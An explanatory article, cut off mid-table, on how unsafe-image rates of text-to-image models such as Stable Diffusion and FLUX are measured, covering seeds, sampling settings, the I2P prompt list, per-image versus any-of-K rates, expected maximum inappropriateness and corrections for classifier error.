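# Estimating how often image generators produce unsafe images: seeds, sampling settings and confidence intervals

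## How a prompt, a seed and a judge produce an unsafe rate

A text-to-image model is a program that generates a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Most current models start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture is left. The noise differs from run to run, so the same prompt produces different pictures. Some of these may contain nudity, gore or other material that the developer does not want the model to produce. To find out how often that happens, researchers generate images from a list of prompts, run an automatic classifier on the images and report the share it flags, which is the unsafe rate. This rate depends heavily on the test as well as on the model.

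Much of this work uses Stable Diffusion, a family of openly available models that dates from 2022 and is based on the design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). FLUX is a newer family from Black Forest Labs, a German company whose team previously worked on latent diffusion and Stable Diffusion, according to movetheneedle.news' *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026). The first FLUX model came out in August 2024, and Black Forest Labs announced the latest on 3 December 2026 in *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026). The core network is a convolutional U-Net in early Stable Diffusion models and a transformer in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, as *Ultra-High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2025) explains.

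### From prompt to label

In this example, Stable Diffusion receives the invented prompt "wounded soldier resting in a trench, oil painting". A text encoder first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns them into numbers that the image network can use. Stable Diffusion's encoder is CLIP, a network that links text with images. CLIP takes at most 77 tokens, so in the standard setup any text beyond that limit has no effect on the picture.

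The software then draws the starting noise. Stable Diffusion works on a latent, a compressed form of the image. The first latent is pure noise, with every entry drawn at random from the standard normal distribution, a bell curve (*BoxDiff*, 2023). The seed is the number that sets the random number generator before this draw. The same seed gives the same noise, and it also gives the same image if the prompt, model, software and settings are the same.

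In practice, repeating a run reproduces an image only approximately. Hugging Face's *Reproducibility*, a page in the documentation of the Diffusers software library, describes results as matching across releases and platforms "within a certain tolerance range". Graphics cards and ordinary processors use different random number generators, and some operations on graphics cards are not fully deterministic. The page also warns that a generator's state changes each time the program draws from it, so a script that sets the seed once and then makes five images gets five different images. "Seed 0" in a paper can therefore mean one starting latent or a series of them.

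The denoising loop then begins. The network receives the noisy latent and the encoded prompt, and predicts the noise in the latent. The program removes part of that noise, passes the cleaner latent back to the network and repeats. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2023) puts the usual number of rounds at around 50. FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 instead predict a velocity, which is the direction in which the latent should move to get from noise to a clean image. *Haste Makes Waste?* (Ziv and Sharif, 2026) describes how a numerical solver then follows this direction step by step. The two schemes work alike for the purpose of counting unsafe images. When the loop ends, a decoder expands the latent into pixels, producing the finished image of the soldier in his trench.

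Some procedures also add a little fresh noise at every step, and the seed controls that noise as well. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) tested whether the starting noise or the added noise matters by switching from one seed to another early, midway or late in a 40-step run. The picture depended on the starting noise, and the later switches made no visible difference. But the test used a procedure called DDIM, which normally adds no noise after the start, so the result may not apply to procedures that do.

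The last component is the judge, the automatic classifier that labels the finished image safe or unsafe. Schramowski and colleagues combined Q16, which covers a broad range of offensive content, with NudeNet, which detects nudity. They counted only exposed genitalia from NudeNet and treated an image as unsafe if either classifier flagged it. Judges flag some safe images and miss some unsafe ones, so a label may differ from what a person would say about the picture. The unsafe rate is the average label over all images, with unsafe as 1 and safe as 0. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, Schramowski and colleagues found a rate of 39% across 47,030 images, ten for each of 4,703 prompts.

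Several choices affect the image. The guidance scale sets how strongly the prompt steers each denoising step. The sampler, such as DDIM, is the numerical procedure that uses the network's predictions to compute the next, less noisy latent. The step count is the number of denoising steps the sampler takes. Distillation trains a new model to reach in about one to eight steps a result that takes the original model dozens. Developers often release both kinds of model. For example, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) announced a base model for fine-tuning and a step-distilled one for fast generation.

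The word "distillation" has a second meaning, which can cause confusion. FLUX Dev, an open version of FLUX, is made by what Ziv and Sharif call guidance distillation, which builds the effect of guidance into a single prediction. FLUX Dev still takes 50 steps by default, so it is not a few-step model.

### What the rate is a rate of

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, give a formal definition. They trained the same image model on collections of pictures that differed in how many unsafe images they contained, and so needed an outcome that they could compare across the resulting models. Their unsafe generation rate is

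q = Pr[G(y) = 1], with prompt t drawn from π and image y drawn from the model given t.

Here π is the prompt distribution, which specifies which prompts occur and how often, and G is the judge, which returns 1 for an unsafe image. The generation settings do not appear in the formula because they are part of how the model produces y. The target is the probability that a given judge flags an image generated by a given model, with given settings, from a fresh seed and a prompt drawn from a given distribution.

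The unsafe rate depends heavily on the prompts. One model that Friedrich and colleagues trained produced 9 unsafe images on 1,000 harmless prompts (0.9%) and 2,053 on 9,000 adversarial ones (22.8%). The combined rate of 20.6% reflects the mix of nine adversarial prompts to every harmless one. Reweighting the published counts gives 11.9% if the two kinds of prompt are equally common, and 1.1% if one prompt in a hundred is adversarial. All of these percentages describe the same model, and none is its "true" rate without a stated mix of prompts.

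Changing the judge also changes the rate, even though the images stay the same. For a model whose training data contained no images labelled unsafe, the four judges in *No Safe Dose* gave rates from 9.2% to 19.3%. The model affects the rate too, and measuring that effect is usually the goal. Raising the unsafe share of the training data from 0% to 1.2% moved the rate from 16.6% to 20.6% under the main judge, a smaller difference than the spread between judges. Comparing one model under a strict judge with another under a lenient one could therefore easily rank them in the wrong order.

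The unsafe rate also depends on the sampling settings. When Ziv and Sharif cut FLUX Dev from 50 steps to 16, keeping the same prompts and weights, the share of images that NudeNet flagged rose from 25.6% to 28.1%. Running the model at 16 steps to save time therefore estimates only the 16-step rate. Using more prompts would make that estimate more precise, but the 50-step rate would still be unknown.

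The definition averages over all seeds, so drawing new seeds changes the estimate but not q. Friedrich and colleagues put the standard error of a rate from 10,000 images at about 0.4 percentage points. A repeat with the same prompts and new seeds might therefore give 20.3% or 20.9% instead of 20.6%, and larger gaps should be rare. Generating more images reduces this scatter but not the gap between two judges or two prompt lists.

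Seeds are random numbers, but a particular seed can affect images in similar ways across different prompts. In *All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024), which studied prompts that ask for several objects at once, seed 50 gave a correct image in 14 of 16 cases and seed 23 in only 3. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* used 1,024 seeds, 22,512 prompts and two models to generate about 46 million images. A classifier could identify an image's seed with over 99.9% accuracy, and some seeds tended to produce greyscale pictures or borders whatever the prompt.

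Both works covered composition, style and quality, so they don't show that some seeds are markedly less safe than others. But a study that uses seed 0 for every prompt is, strictly speaking, estimating the unsafe rate for seed 0 alone, however many prompts it has. Using different seeds for different prompts avoids this problem without generating more images.

### The unsafe probability of a single prompt

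Behind the overall rate lies a separate probability for each prompt. Write p_i for the chance that a fresh seed gives an unsafe image for prompt i, with the model, the other settings and the judge fixed. Three invented prompts show the range:

| Invented prompt | p_i | Unsafe images among ten |
|---|---|---|
| "bowl of lemons on a windowsill" | 0 | always 0 |
| "wounded soldier resting in a trench, oil painting" | 0.3 | varies, 3 on average |
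| "battlefield after a massacre, blood everywhere" | 1 | always 10 |

For the lemon and massacre prompts, one image gives the same unsafe rate as a hundred, because every seed leads to the same label. For the soldier prompt, some seeds produce a bandaged man asleep and others produce an open wound, which the judge flags. This prompt's unsafe rate is 0.3, but a single image can only give an estimate of 0 or 1. With ten images, only about 27% of batches contain exactly three unsafe ones. About 15% contain five or more, and roughly one batch in 35 contains none.

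If the three prompts count equally, the rate is the average of their probabilities, (0 + 0.3 + 1) / 3, or about 43%. In general, for a fixed list of N equally weighted prompts, q is the mean of the p_i. The mean doesn't show how the probabilities are spread. Three prompts with a p_i of 0.43 each would have the same rate as the lemons, the soldier and the massacre, but each of them could produce either a safe or an unsafe image.

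A study estimates p_i from the share of unsafe images among the few it generates for that prompt. *Safe Latent Diffusion* prints shares of 20%, 60% and 80% next to example prompts. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) generated ten images for each of 1,184 prompts on each of seven models, 82,880 images in total, and computed an unsafe score for every pair of prompt and model. Scoring each pair separately is right because p_i depends on the model as well as the prompt. The soldier prompt may have a p_i of 0.3 on one model and 0.05 on another. The value also depends on the judge, and one that looks only for nudity would probably put the prompt near 0 on both models.

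### Inappropriate Image Prompts

The best-known list of prompts for this kind of measurement is Inappropriate Image Prompts, or I2P, which Schramowski and colleagues published with *Safe Latent Diffusion*. They wanted prompts written by real people, so they took them from Lexica, a searchable collection of users' Stable Diffusion images and their prompts. In September and October 2022 they searched for keywords such as "bullying", "suicide", "nudity" and "vandalism" and kept the prompts of the top 250 images for each. They report 26 keywords, though their printed list has 25. After they removed duplicates, 4,703 prompts remained, each in at least one of seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity.

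Lexica's search uses CLIP to compare the query with the images, not with the text of the prompts. A prompt therefore entered I2P because Stable Diffusion had already made an image from it that resembled the keyword. This helps explain why the prompts look so harmless. A tool that scores text for toxic language rated only 1.5% of them as toxic, and Schramowski and colleagues found only a weak link between a prompt's toxicity score and unsafe images.

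I2P over-represents prompts that produced an unsafe image at least once in Stable Diffusion in 2022, with whatever seed the original user had, so an unsafe rate measured on it is weak evidence about ordinary use. A prompt on the list also may not produce an unsafe image again with another seed or in FLUX.

Each entry comes with an estimate of its p_i for Stable Diffusion, based on ten images, and is labeled "hard" if at least half of those images were inappropriate. Ten images are too few to assign this label reliably. If the ten seeds are independent draws, a prompt with a true p_i of 0.4 would still be labeled "hard" in about 37% of batches.

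I2P also stores the seed, guidance scale and image size that Schramowski and colleagues used for each prompt. A later study can use each prompt's stored guidance scale or apply one value to the whole list, but these are different measurements. The dataset has no field for the sampler or the step count, although its documentation describes the stored information as sufficient to reproduce the original images. An appendix to the paper names the sampler, a linear multistep method. Each prompt has one stored seed for ten images. That seed can supply ten starting latents if the generator keeps running, but a rerun must draw them in the same order to get the same ten pictures.

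Losing the seed matters little when estimating the rate, because other seeds estimate the same q. A missing step count is a bigger problem, because anyone repeating the test has to guess it, and a wrong guess changes the q being estimated.

I2P remains in use. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) kept the method of generating ten images per prompt and relying on a flag from either Q16 or NudeNet, and applied it to newer transformer-based models. Ziv and Sharif, who were mainly interested in nudity, found the I2P prompts not explicit enough, so they moved those results to an appendix and based their main figures on 1,000 prompts from the NSFW-56k collection.

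## Counting unsafe images or counting unsafe prompts

A study that generates several images per prompt can report either the share of images that the judge flags or the share of prompts with at least one flagged image. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* reports both for I2P, with ten images for each of the 4,703 prompts. For FLUX.1 Dev, the judge flagged 24.74% of the images, but 53.97% of the prompts produced at least one flagged image. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the two figures were 45.71% and 77.79%.

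Both figures in each pair describe the same images with the same labels. The paper calls both an attack success rate (ASR), "line-level" for images and "prompt-level" for prompts. Without the qualifier, a reader cannot tell which rate is meant, and for FLUX.1 Dev the two differ by more than a factor of two. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on attack success rates that do not measure the same thing.

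### The two rates and the shares behind them

Suppose a study has N prompts and generates K images for each. Write b_ik = 1 if the judge flags image k of prompt i, and b_ik = 0 if it does not. The share of unsafe images for prompt i is

u_i = (b_i1 + b_i2 + … + b_iK) / K.

This share is the study's estimate of p_i, the prompt's unsafe probability. With ten images it can take eleven values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The two rates are then

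per-image rate = (u_1 + u_2 + … + u_N) / N

per-prompt rate (any-of-K) = (number of prompts with u_i > 0) / N.

The first formula assumes that every prompt has the same number of images. Missing images also distort the second formula, because a prompt with only six images has fewer chances to produce an unsafe one. For final I2P figures, the paper that proposes the SafeDIG defence recommends a strict mode, which stops the evaluation unless each of the 4,703 prompts has exactly ten images.

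The fullest summary is the distribution of unsafe shares across prompts, which shows how many prompts had no unsafe images out of ten, how many had one, and so on up to ten. The per-image rate is the mean of this distribution, and the any-of-10 rate is the fraction of prompts with at least one unsafe image.

Suppose one model produces an unsafe image half the time on every prompt, while another always produces one on half of the prompts and never on the rest. Both have a per-image rate of 50%, but their any-of-10 rates (the share of prompts that produce at least one unsafe image in 10 tries) are 99.9% and 50%. The developer of the second model could fix the problem by blocking the unsafe half of the prompts, which would not work for the first.

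The per-image rate measures how much of a model's output is unsafe. If users' prompts resemble the test list, a moderation team can use it to estimate how many unsafe images to expect in a million. It is also the chance that a user who generates a single image gets an unsafe one. The any-of-K rate is the chance that a user who generates K images from a random prompt on the list sees at least one that the judge would flag.

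Ziv and Sharif had such retries in mind when they introduced NudeNet@k and SD-Checker@k. Both are any-of-k rates, the first judged by NudeNet and the second by the safety checker that came with early Stable Diffusion releases. They set k to 5 throughout. On their 1,000 nudity prompts, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large had a NudeNet rate of 24.3% and a NudeNet@5 rate of 52.4%. With SD-Checker, the rates were 54.2% and 81.5%.

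They give two reasons for the extra metrics. An attacker can query a model repeatedly until it produces something unsafe, so a rate that allows several tries is closer to the real threat. Few-step models may also produce less varied images, in which case a retry would change less. Still, an any-of-K rate models a simplified user who repeats the same prompt word for word exactly K times. Real attackers also reword their prompts, and ordinary users stop once they have a picture they like.

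### Why any-of-K depends on K

One more image can move a prompt from the safe group to the unsafe group, but never back. The any-of-K rate of a growing set of images can therefore only rise or stay the same. If the seeds are independent draws, the chance that all K images for prompt i are safe is (1 − p_i)^K, and the expected rate is

expected any-of-K rate = average over prompts of 1 − (1 − p_i)^K.

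The lemons, the soldier and the massacre from the previous section, with unsafe probabilities of 0, 0.3 and 1, give these expected values:

| Images per prompt (K) | Per-image rate | Any-of-K rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.3% | 43.3% |
| 5 | 43.3% | 61.1% |
| 10 | 43.3% | 65.7% |
| no limit | 43.3% | 66.7% |

At K = 1 the two rates are the same. As K grows, only the soldier prompt raises the any-of-K rate, because the lemons prompt never produces an unsafe image and the massacre prompt already produces one on the first try. The any-of-K rate levels off at the share of prompts whose p_i is above zero. If the judge occasionally flags harmless pictures of any kind, no prompt has a p_i of zero, and with enough images the rate would reach 100% for any model.

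An any-of-5 rate and an any-of-10 rate are therefore different measurements, even if everything else matches. For FLUX.1 Dev, Ziv and Sharif report a NudeNet@5 rate of 55.7%, which is close to the any-of-10 rate of 53.97% on I2P only by coincidence. Their rate would almost certainly have been higher with ten images per prompt, and the two studies also used different prompts, judges and step counts.

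A study with ten images per prompt can still work out what it would have found with five. If the judge flagged m of the K images for a prompt, the chance that a random selection of k of them contains at least one flagged image is

1 − C(K − m, k) / C(K, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. A prompt with one unsafe image in ten has a 50% chance of showing it in a selection of five. With three unsafe images in ten, the chance is 92%. Averaging over all prompts gives an any-of-5 rate without generating anything new. The calculation needs the count for every prompt, and the two overall rates are not enough. There is also no equally safe way to go from five images to ten, because a prompt with no unsafe images in five may have a p_i of 0 or of 0.1.

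### How the unsafe images spread over the prompts

The same per-image rate can correspond to very different any-of-K rates. If the judge flags 24.74% of the images and there are ten per prompt, the any-of-10 rate could be anywhere from 24.74%, if the unsafe images all come from prompts that produce only unsafe images, to 100%, if every prompt produces two or three unsafe images.

Some prompts produce unsafe images more often than others. If every I2P prompt produced unsafe images at FLUX.1 Dev's published rate of 0.2474, about 94% of the prompts would have at least one unsafe image among ten. The actual figure was 54%. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, equal probabilities would give 99.8%, compared with an actual 78%. Images from the same prompt therefore tend to get the same label, and the intraclass correlation measures how strong this tendency is.

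How concentrated the unsafe images are in a few prompts depends on the prompt list. The SafeDIG paper also tested the image model Qwen-Image on MM-SafetyBench, a set of harmful requests on topics such as fraud, malware and legal advice. On the economic-harm requests, the judge flagged only 18.2% of the images, but 79.1% of the prompts had at least one flagged image out of ten. If every image had independently had the same chance of being flagged, 87% of the prompts would have had at least one. The prompts with any flagged images had an average of 2.3.

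Models can change places too. On I2P, the judge flagged 42.57% of the images from a model called PixArt and 41.66% of those from Qwen-Image, which makes PixArt slightly worse. By prompts, Qwen-Image is clearly worse, with 75.73% against 66.38%. PixArt had an average of 6.4 unsafe images for each prompt that produced any, and Qwen-Image had 5.5. (This average is ten times the per-image rate divided by the any-of-10 rate.)

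### When a defence lowers one rate and raises the other

The same thing can happen when researchers add a defence to a model, and whether the defence appears to work at all can then depend on which of the two rates they use. The SafeDIG paper compares SafeDIG with several earlier defences, two of which appear below. SAeUron uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits a model's internal activity into separate features, to find and suppress the features linked to unwanted content. Erasing retrains the model to move away from a chosen concept. The last column is calculated from the two rates.

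| Model and defence | Per-image rate | Any-of-10 rate | Unsafe images per affected prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, none | 45.71% | 77.79% | 5.9 |
| with SAeUron | 39.64% | 84.11% | 4.7 |
| with SafeDIG | 25.69% | 55.36% | 4.6 |
| FLUX.1 Dev, none | 24.74% | 53.97% | 4.6 |
| with SAeUron | 21.02% | 57.31% | 3.7 |
| with Erasing | 23.05% | 58.47% | 3.9 |
| with SafeDIG | 11.51% | 38.01% | 3.0 |

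On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, SAeUron lowered the per-image rate by 6.07 percentage points but raised the any-of-10 rate by 6.32 points. Across the 47,030 images, there were about 2,850 fewer unsafe images but about 300 more prompts with at least one. Prompts that had produced many unsafe images produced fewer, while some that had produced none in ten tries now produced one or two.

Five invented prompts show how both changes can happen together. The numbers are unsafe images out of ten:

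| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C | Prompt D | Prompt E | Per-image rate | Any-of-10 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 10 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 46% | 60% |
| With defence | 7 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 40% | 100% |

The defence removes six unsafe images from prompts A and B and adds three to D and E. The total falls from 23 to 20, so the per-image rate improves. The any-of-10 rate doesn't reflect the improvement on A and B, since both still produce at least one unsafe image in ten tries. It also counts D and E the same as A and B, although D and E have only three unsafe images between them.

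This follows from the formula 1 − (1 − p_i)^K. Lowering a prompt's unsafe probability from 0.9 to 0.6 cuts its contribution to the per-image rate by 0.3, but its chance of producing an unsafe image in ten tries stays above 99.9%. Raising another prompt's probability from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.1 to its contribution but increases its ten-try chance from 0 to 65%. At K = 10, the any-of-K rate mostly responds to changes in prompts that rarely produce unsafe images.

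Whether SAeUron makes the model safer therefore depends on how many images the user generates per prompt. With one image, the defended model is safer, because the any-of-1 rate is the per-image rate. With ten images it is less safe, so the order must reverse somewhere in between. In the invented example it reverses at the second image, where the expected any-of-2 rate is 61% with the defence and 53% without it. The published averages do not show where it reverses for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, so a study with three images per prompt might have found SAeUron either helpful or harmful.

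The reversal is probably not due to chance. If the prompts are a random sample, the standard error of an any-of-10 rate near 78% is about 0.6 points with 4,703 prompts, and the change is ten times as large. The reversal also appears in each of I2P's seven categories. It is strongest for hate prompts, where the per-image rate fell from 57.40% to 49.57% while the any-of-10 rate rose from 82.59% to 94.17%.

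The cause is less clear. Suppressing internal features changes the whole image, which may occasionally make a previously harmless prompt produce something unsafe. It may also produce distorted pictures that the judge wrongly labels as disturbing, in which case the extra unsafe prompts would be measurement errors. SAeUron was designed for U-Net models, and SafeDIG had to adapt it to transformers, so the original version may behave differently.

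On FLUX.1 Dev, SAeUron and Erasing both show the reversal, doing better than no defence when images are counted but worse when prompts are counted. SafeDIG lowered both rates on both models, which is stronger evidence of an improvement than a fall in either rate alone. Ziv and Sharif found two smaller reversals with the defence EraseAnything, both on few-step models. On FLUX Schnell, it lowered the SD-Checker rate from 56.2% to 52.6%, while SD-Checker@5 rose from 80.2% to 81.2%. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, the SD-Checker rate fell from 66.5% to 66.3%, while SD-Checker@5 rose from 86.7% to 87.0%. These rises amount to only ten and three prompts out of 1,000 and could be chance.

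Judge errors affect the any-of-K rate more than the per-image rate. Schramowski and colleagues estimated that the combination of Q16 and NudeNet wrongly flags about 9% of images. If these errors were independent, 61% of harmless prompts would have at least one flagged image among ten. The measured rate for FLUX.1 Dev on I2P is only 54%, even though it includes truly unsafe images. For that model, at least, the errors must be rarer than 9% or occur repeatedly on the same prompts.

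### Expected maximum inappropriateness

A third measure looks at the worst prompt that a user is likely to come across. Schramowski and colleagues introduced it in 2022 as the expected maximum inappropriateness. They drew 25 prompts at random, took the highest share of unsafe images among them, repeated the draw many times and averaged the results:

expected maximum inappropriateness = average of max(u_1, u_2, …, u_25) over random draws of 25 prompts.

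For Stable Diffusion 1.4 on I2P, the value was 0.96, so a user who tries 25 prompts from the list and makes ten images for each should expect at least one prompt to give almost entirely inappropriate images. The value is an average over draws. Because the unsafe share of ten images can only be a multiple of 10%, an average of 0.96 means that in most draws at least one prompt had ten unsafe images out of ten.

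The published value comes with a standard deviation of 0.07, which describes how much the maximum varies from one draw of 25 prompts to the next. It is not a margin of error, and repeating the draw 10,000 times instead of 1,000 would not make it smaller.

A small group of bad prompts can push the measure close to 1. Suppose that 10% of prompts always produce unsafe images and the other 90% never do. A draw of 25 prompts includes at least one of the bad ones about 93% of the time, so the expected maximum is 0.93, although the per-image rate and the any-of-10 rate are both 10%. The measure helps find out whether a model has prompts that fail consistently, but it is a poor guide to how common they are.

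The expected maximum also does a poor job of separating models or categories that already produce unsafe images often. Across the seven I2P categories, the per-image rate for Stable Diffusion 1.4 ranged from 34% to 52%, while the expected maximum ranged only from 0.89 to 1.00. Violence had the second-highest per-image rate, 43%, but the lowest expected maximum.

Safe Latent Diffusion, the defence that Schramowski and colleagues proposed, steers each denoising step away from a written list of unwanted concepts. Its strongest setting cut the per-image rate from 39% to 9%, but the expected maximum fell only from 0.96 to 0.60, and its standard deviation rose from 0.07 to 0.19. Schramowski and colleagues took the larger variation as a sign of outliers, meaning a few prompts that the defence handles badly. Only some draws of 25 would include one of these prompts, so the maximum would vary more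 between draws.

*Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (2023) describes a similar pattern for a range of image models. It compared negative prompts, which list unwanted content, with SEGA, which steers the image away from a concept during denoising. Both methods strongly reduced the per-image rates, but the expected maxima varied widely. The paper also attributes this variation to outlier prompts that keep producing inappropriate images.

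These outliers may partly come from the judge. Schramowski and colleagues calculated the expected maximum for 10 to 200 prompts. With 200 prompts and the strongest defence, it reached about 50% for sexual content and almost 100% for shocking content. They attributed part of this gap to the defence working better in one category than in the other, but much of it to Q16's many false positives. They warned that the effect of these false positives "quickly amplifies" as the number of prompts grows, because the measure keeps only the highest value. They questioned whether the measure suits large numbers of prompts when false positives are common, and reported only the 25-prompt version in the main paper.

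This effect can be strong even when every prompt is harmless. If the judge wrongly flags 9% of images at random, the expected maximum is about 0.30 for 25 prompts and 0.40 for 200. The increase is modest because ten independent errors on one prompt almost never happen. It can be much larger when errors cluster. Suppose the judge always misreads one motif, such as red paint, and 2% of the harmless prompts contain it. A draw of 25 prompts has a 40% chance of including at least one of them, and a draw of 200 has a 98% chance. The expected maximum therefore rises from 0.40 to 0.98, while the per-image rate stays at 2% and no image is unsafe.

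The expected maxima of two studies are therefore comparable only if both sampled the same number of prompts and used the same K. With a smaller K, the shares are based on fewer images, so they vary more and produce higher maxima by chance.

### One name for two measurements

Since 2022, the name "expected maximum inappropriateness" has acquired a second meaning. Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small controller that watches the denoising process and weakens unsafe content as it emerges. They generated only one image per prompt. Each image receives a score between 0 and 1 that combines NudeNet with OpenAI's moderation tool, and a score above 0.5 makes it unsafe. Their expected maximum inappropriateness is the highest score in a random batch of 25 images, averaged over many batches:

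average of max(s_1, s_2, …, s_25), where s is the score of a single image.

The 2022 measure would have been little use in this design. With one image per prompt, every share is either 0 or 1, so the maximum is 1 whenever the batch contains an unsafe image. With Han and Lee's method, Stable Diffusion 1.5 still produced unsafe images 21% of the time on ordinary I2P prompts. At that rate, 99.7% of batches would contain at least one, and the expected maximum would round to 1.00 with or without the defence. Using the score instead of the share makes it possible to tell the methods apart.

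But the change is easy to miss. The formula is in an appendix, while the main text still describes the metric in the 2022 sense, as the "maximum proportion of inappropriate images" that a user should expect in a batch of 25 prompts. The values also look similar. Schramowski and colleagues reported 0.96 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, and Han and Lee report 0.95 for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

Han and Lee report 0.68 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with their defence. Under the 2022 definition, this would mean that about seven in ten images from the worst prompt were unsafe. Under their own definition, it means that the highest score in a typical batch was 0.68, not far above the threshold of 0.5, and it does not show how often the same prompt would produce another unsafe image. For the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, the 2022 paper gives 0.60 and Han and Lee give 0.71. Because the definitions differ,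 the higher value is not evidence that Safe Latent Diffusion has become weaker or works less well on the newer version of Stable Diffusion.

Both meanings were in use in 2026. The SafeDIG paper, from May of that year, follows the 2022 definition, with 25 prompts per draw and 10,000 draws, but calls the result a "bootstrap robustness metric". When a paper gives no formula, the number of images per prompt is a useful clue to which meaning it uses, because a maximum share can fall between 0 and 1 only if there are at least two images per prompt.

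## How the judge shapes the rate

How much a judge's errors distort the measured unsafe rate depends on the true rate. The same judge can give an almost exact estimate for a model that often produces unsafe images and an estimate several times too high for a model that rarely does.

A judge that gives yes-or-no labels has a sensitivity, which is the share of truly unsafe images it flags, and a false-positive rate, which is the share of safe images it flags. Human labels usually serve as the reference for which images are truly unsafe, but people disagree too. Two annotators labelled 400 generated images for *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, and their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, was 0.786. They settled the disputed images by discussion.

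### From the true rate to the observed rate

Flagged images come from two groups: the unsafe images that the judge catches and the safe ones that it flags by mistake. Adding the two gives

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, uses the same equation for language models that grade the answers of other models. Suppose that a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and that it labels 10,000 images from each of two models:

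| | True rate 30% | True rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe images flagged | 2,700 of 3,000 | 90 of 100 |
| Safe images flagged | 350 of 7,000 | 495 of 9,900 |
| Observed rate | 30.5% | 5.85% |

For the first model, the 300 misses and the 350 false alarms nearly cancel out. For the second, the judge misses 10 images and wrongly flags 495, so the observed rate is almost six times the true one and 85% of the flags are wrong. A defence that halved the second model's true rate to 0.5% would lower the observed rate only from 5.85% to 5.43%, so a reader would probably conclude that it had little effect.

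### Working back to the true rate

The equation also works in reverse. Subtracting the false-positive rate from the observed rate and dividing by what remains of the sensitivity gives

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. The denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags safe and unsafe images at the same rate, in which case no correction is possible. To estimate the two error rates, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a calibration set, a sample of outputs that both people and the judge have labelled.

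*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a judge that decided whether two reviews of a scientific paper made the same criticism. The judge had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a false-positive rate of 3.2%. The correction mattered most for raw rates of around 5% to 8%, and it changed rates near 20% by less than one percentage point. For this judge, the formula turns a raw 5% into 2.1% but leaves a raw 20% at 20%.

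The correction is least reliable when unsafe images are rare, which is also when it matters most. If researchers put the false-positive rate at 4% or 6% instead of the correct 5%, they would correct the observed 5.85% in the table to 2.2% or −0.2%, when the true rate is 1%. The same errors would move the other model's corrected rate only to 30.8% or 29.2%. Even after labelling 1,000 safe images by hand, the uncertainty around a 5% false-positive rate would be about 1.4 points in either direction. For rare harm it is often better to have people check every flagged image, which in this example means 585 images instead of 10,000. This removes the false positives but doesn't find the unsafe images that the judge missed.

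Many papers give too little information about their judge's errors to correct the unsafe rate. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* compared three judges with its 400 human labels and found agreement of 59.0% for Stable Diffusion's safety checker, 73.5% for a classifier called Unsafe Diffusion and 89.2% for OpenAI's moderation tool. It chose the third, but an agreement rate doesn't separate false alarms from misses. The moderation tool's unsafe rate on those images could be from 10.8 points too high, if all its errors were false alarms, to 10.8 points too low, if all were misses.

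### How much of the 9% is error

The 9% false-positive rate that Schramowski and colleagues estimated for their judge comes from the results of their own defence. In the caption of their main results, they wrote that it was roughly equal to the rates under the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, which were 9% overall. In other words, they believed that most of the images still flagged were harmless. (Their main text calls these images "false negatives", apparently a slip.)

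If the false-positive rate is 9%, the 39% for the undefended model also includes false positives. The corrected rate is 33% if the judge flags every unsafe image and 42% if it flags 80% of them, so the published rate could be too high or too low. For the defended model, the corrected rate is zero whatever share of unsafe images the judge flags.

That zero follows from the assumption and is not evidence that the defence works perfectly. Schramowski and colleagues did not report a count of human labels behind the 9%. If half of the flags under the strongest setting were correct, at least 4.5% of the images would still be unsafe. A single false-positive rate probably doesn't fit all of I2P, because the share of images flagged under this setting ranged from 6% for sexual content to 14% for violence. The defence may also produce more borderline pictures, because Schramowski and colleagues observed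 that Q16 still flagged images in which the offensive content was much reduced.

Harmless prompts offer another way to estimate false positives. Friedrich and colleagues ran 1,000 of them through each of seven models, and their main judge flagged between 0.5% and 1.5% of the images, which they attributed to classifier noise. The false positive rate is probably higher for adversarial prompts. A safe image from a prompt about a knife attack looks more like an unsafe image than a picture of a bowl of fruit does, so the judge is more likely to flag it by mistake.

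A judge's accuracy also depends on the source of the images. *UnsafeBench* (2024) tested judges on photographs from the web and on AI-generated images. Stable Diffusion's safety filter had an F1 score of 0.833 on the photographs and 0.727 on the generated images. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of unsafe images caught. A judge trained only on generated images did better on those. A calibration set should therefore come from the model under test, with the same kind of prompts.

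### Four judges, one set of images

Friedrich and colleagues had four judges label the same images. The models in the first two columns below differ only in their training data. The model in the third column also has a different text encoder, SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP retrained to suppress unsafe concepts.

| Judge | No unsafe training images | 1.2% unsafe training images | No unsafe training images, SafeCLIP |
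|---|---|---|---|
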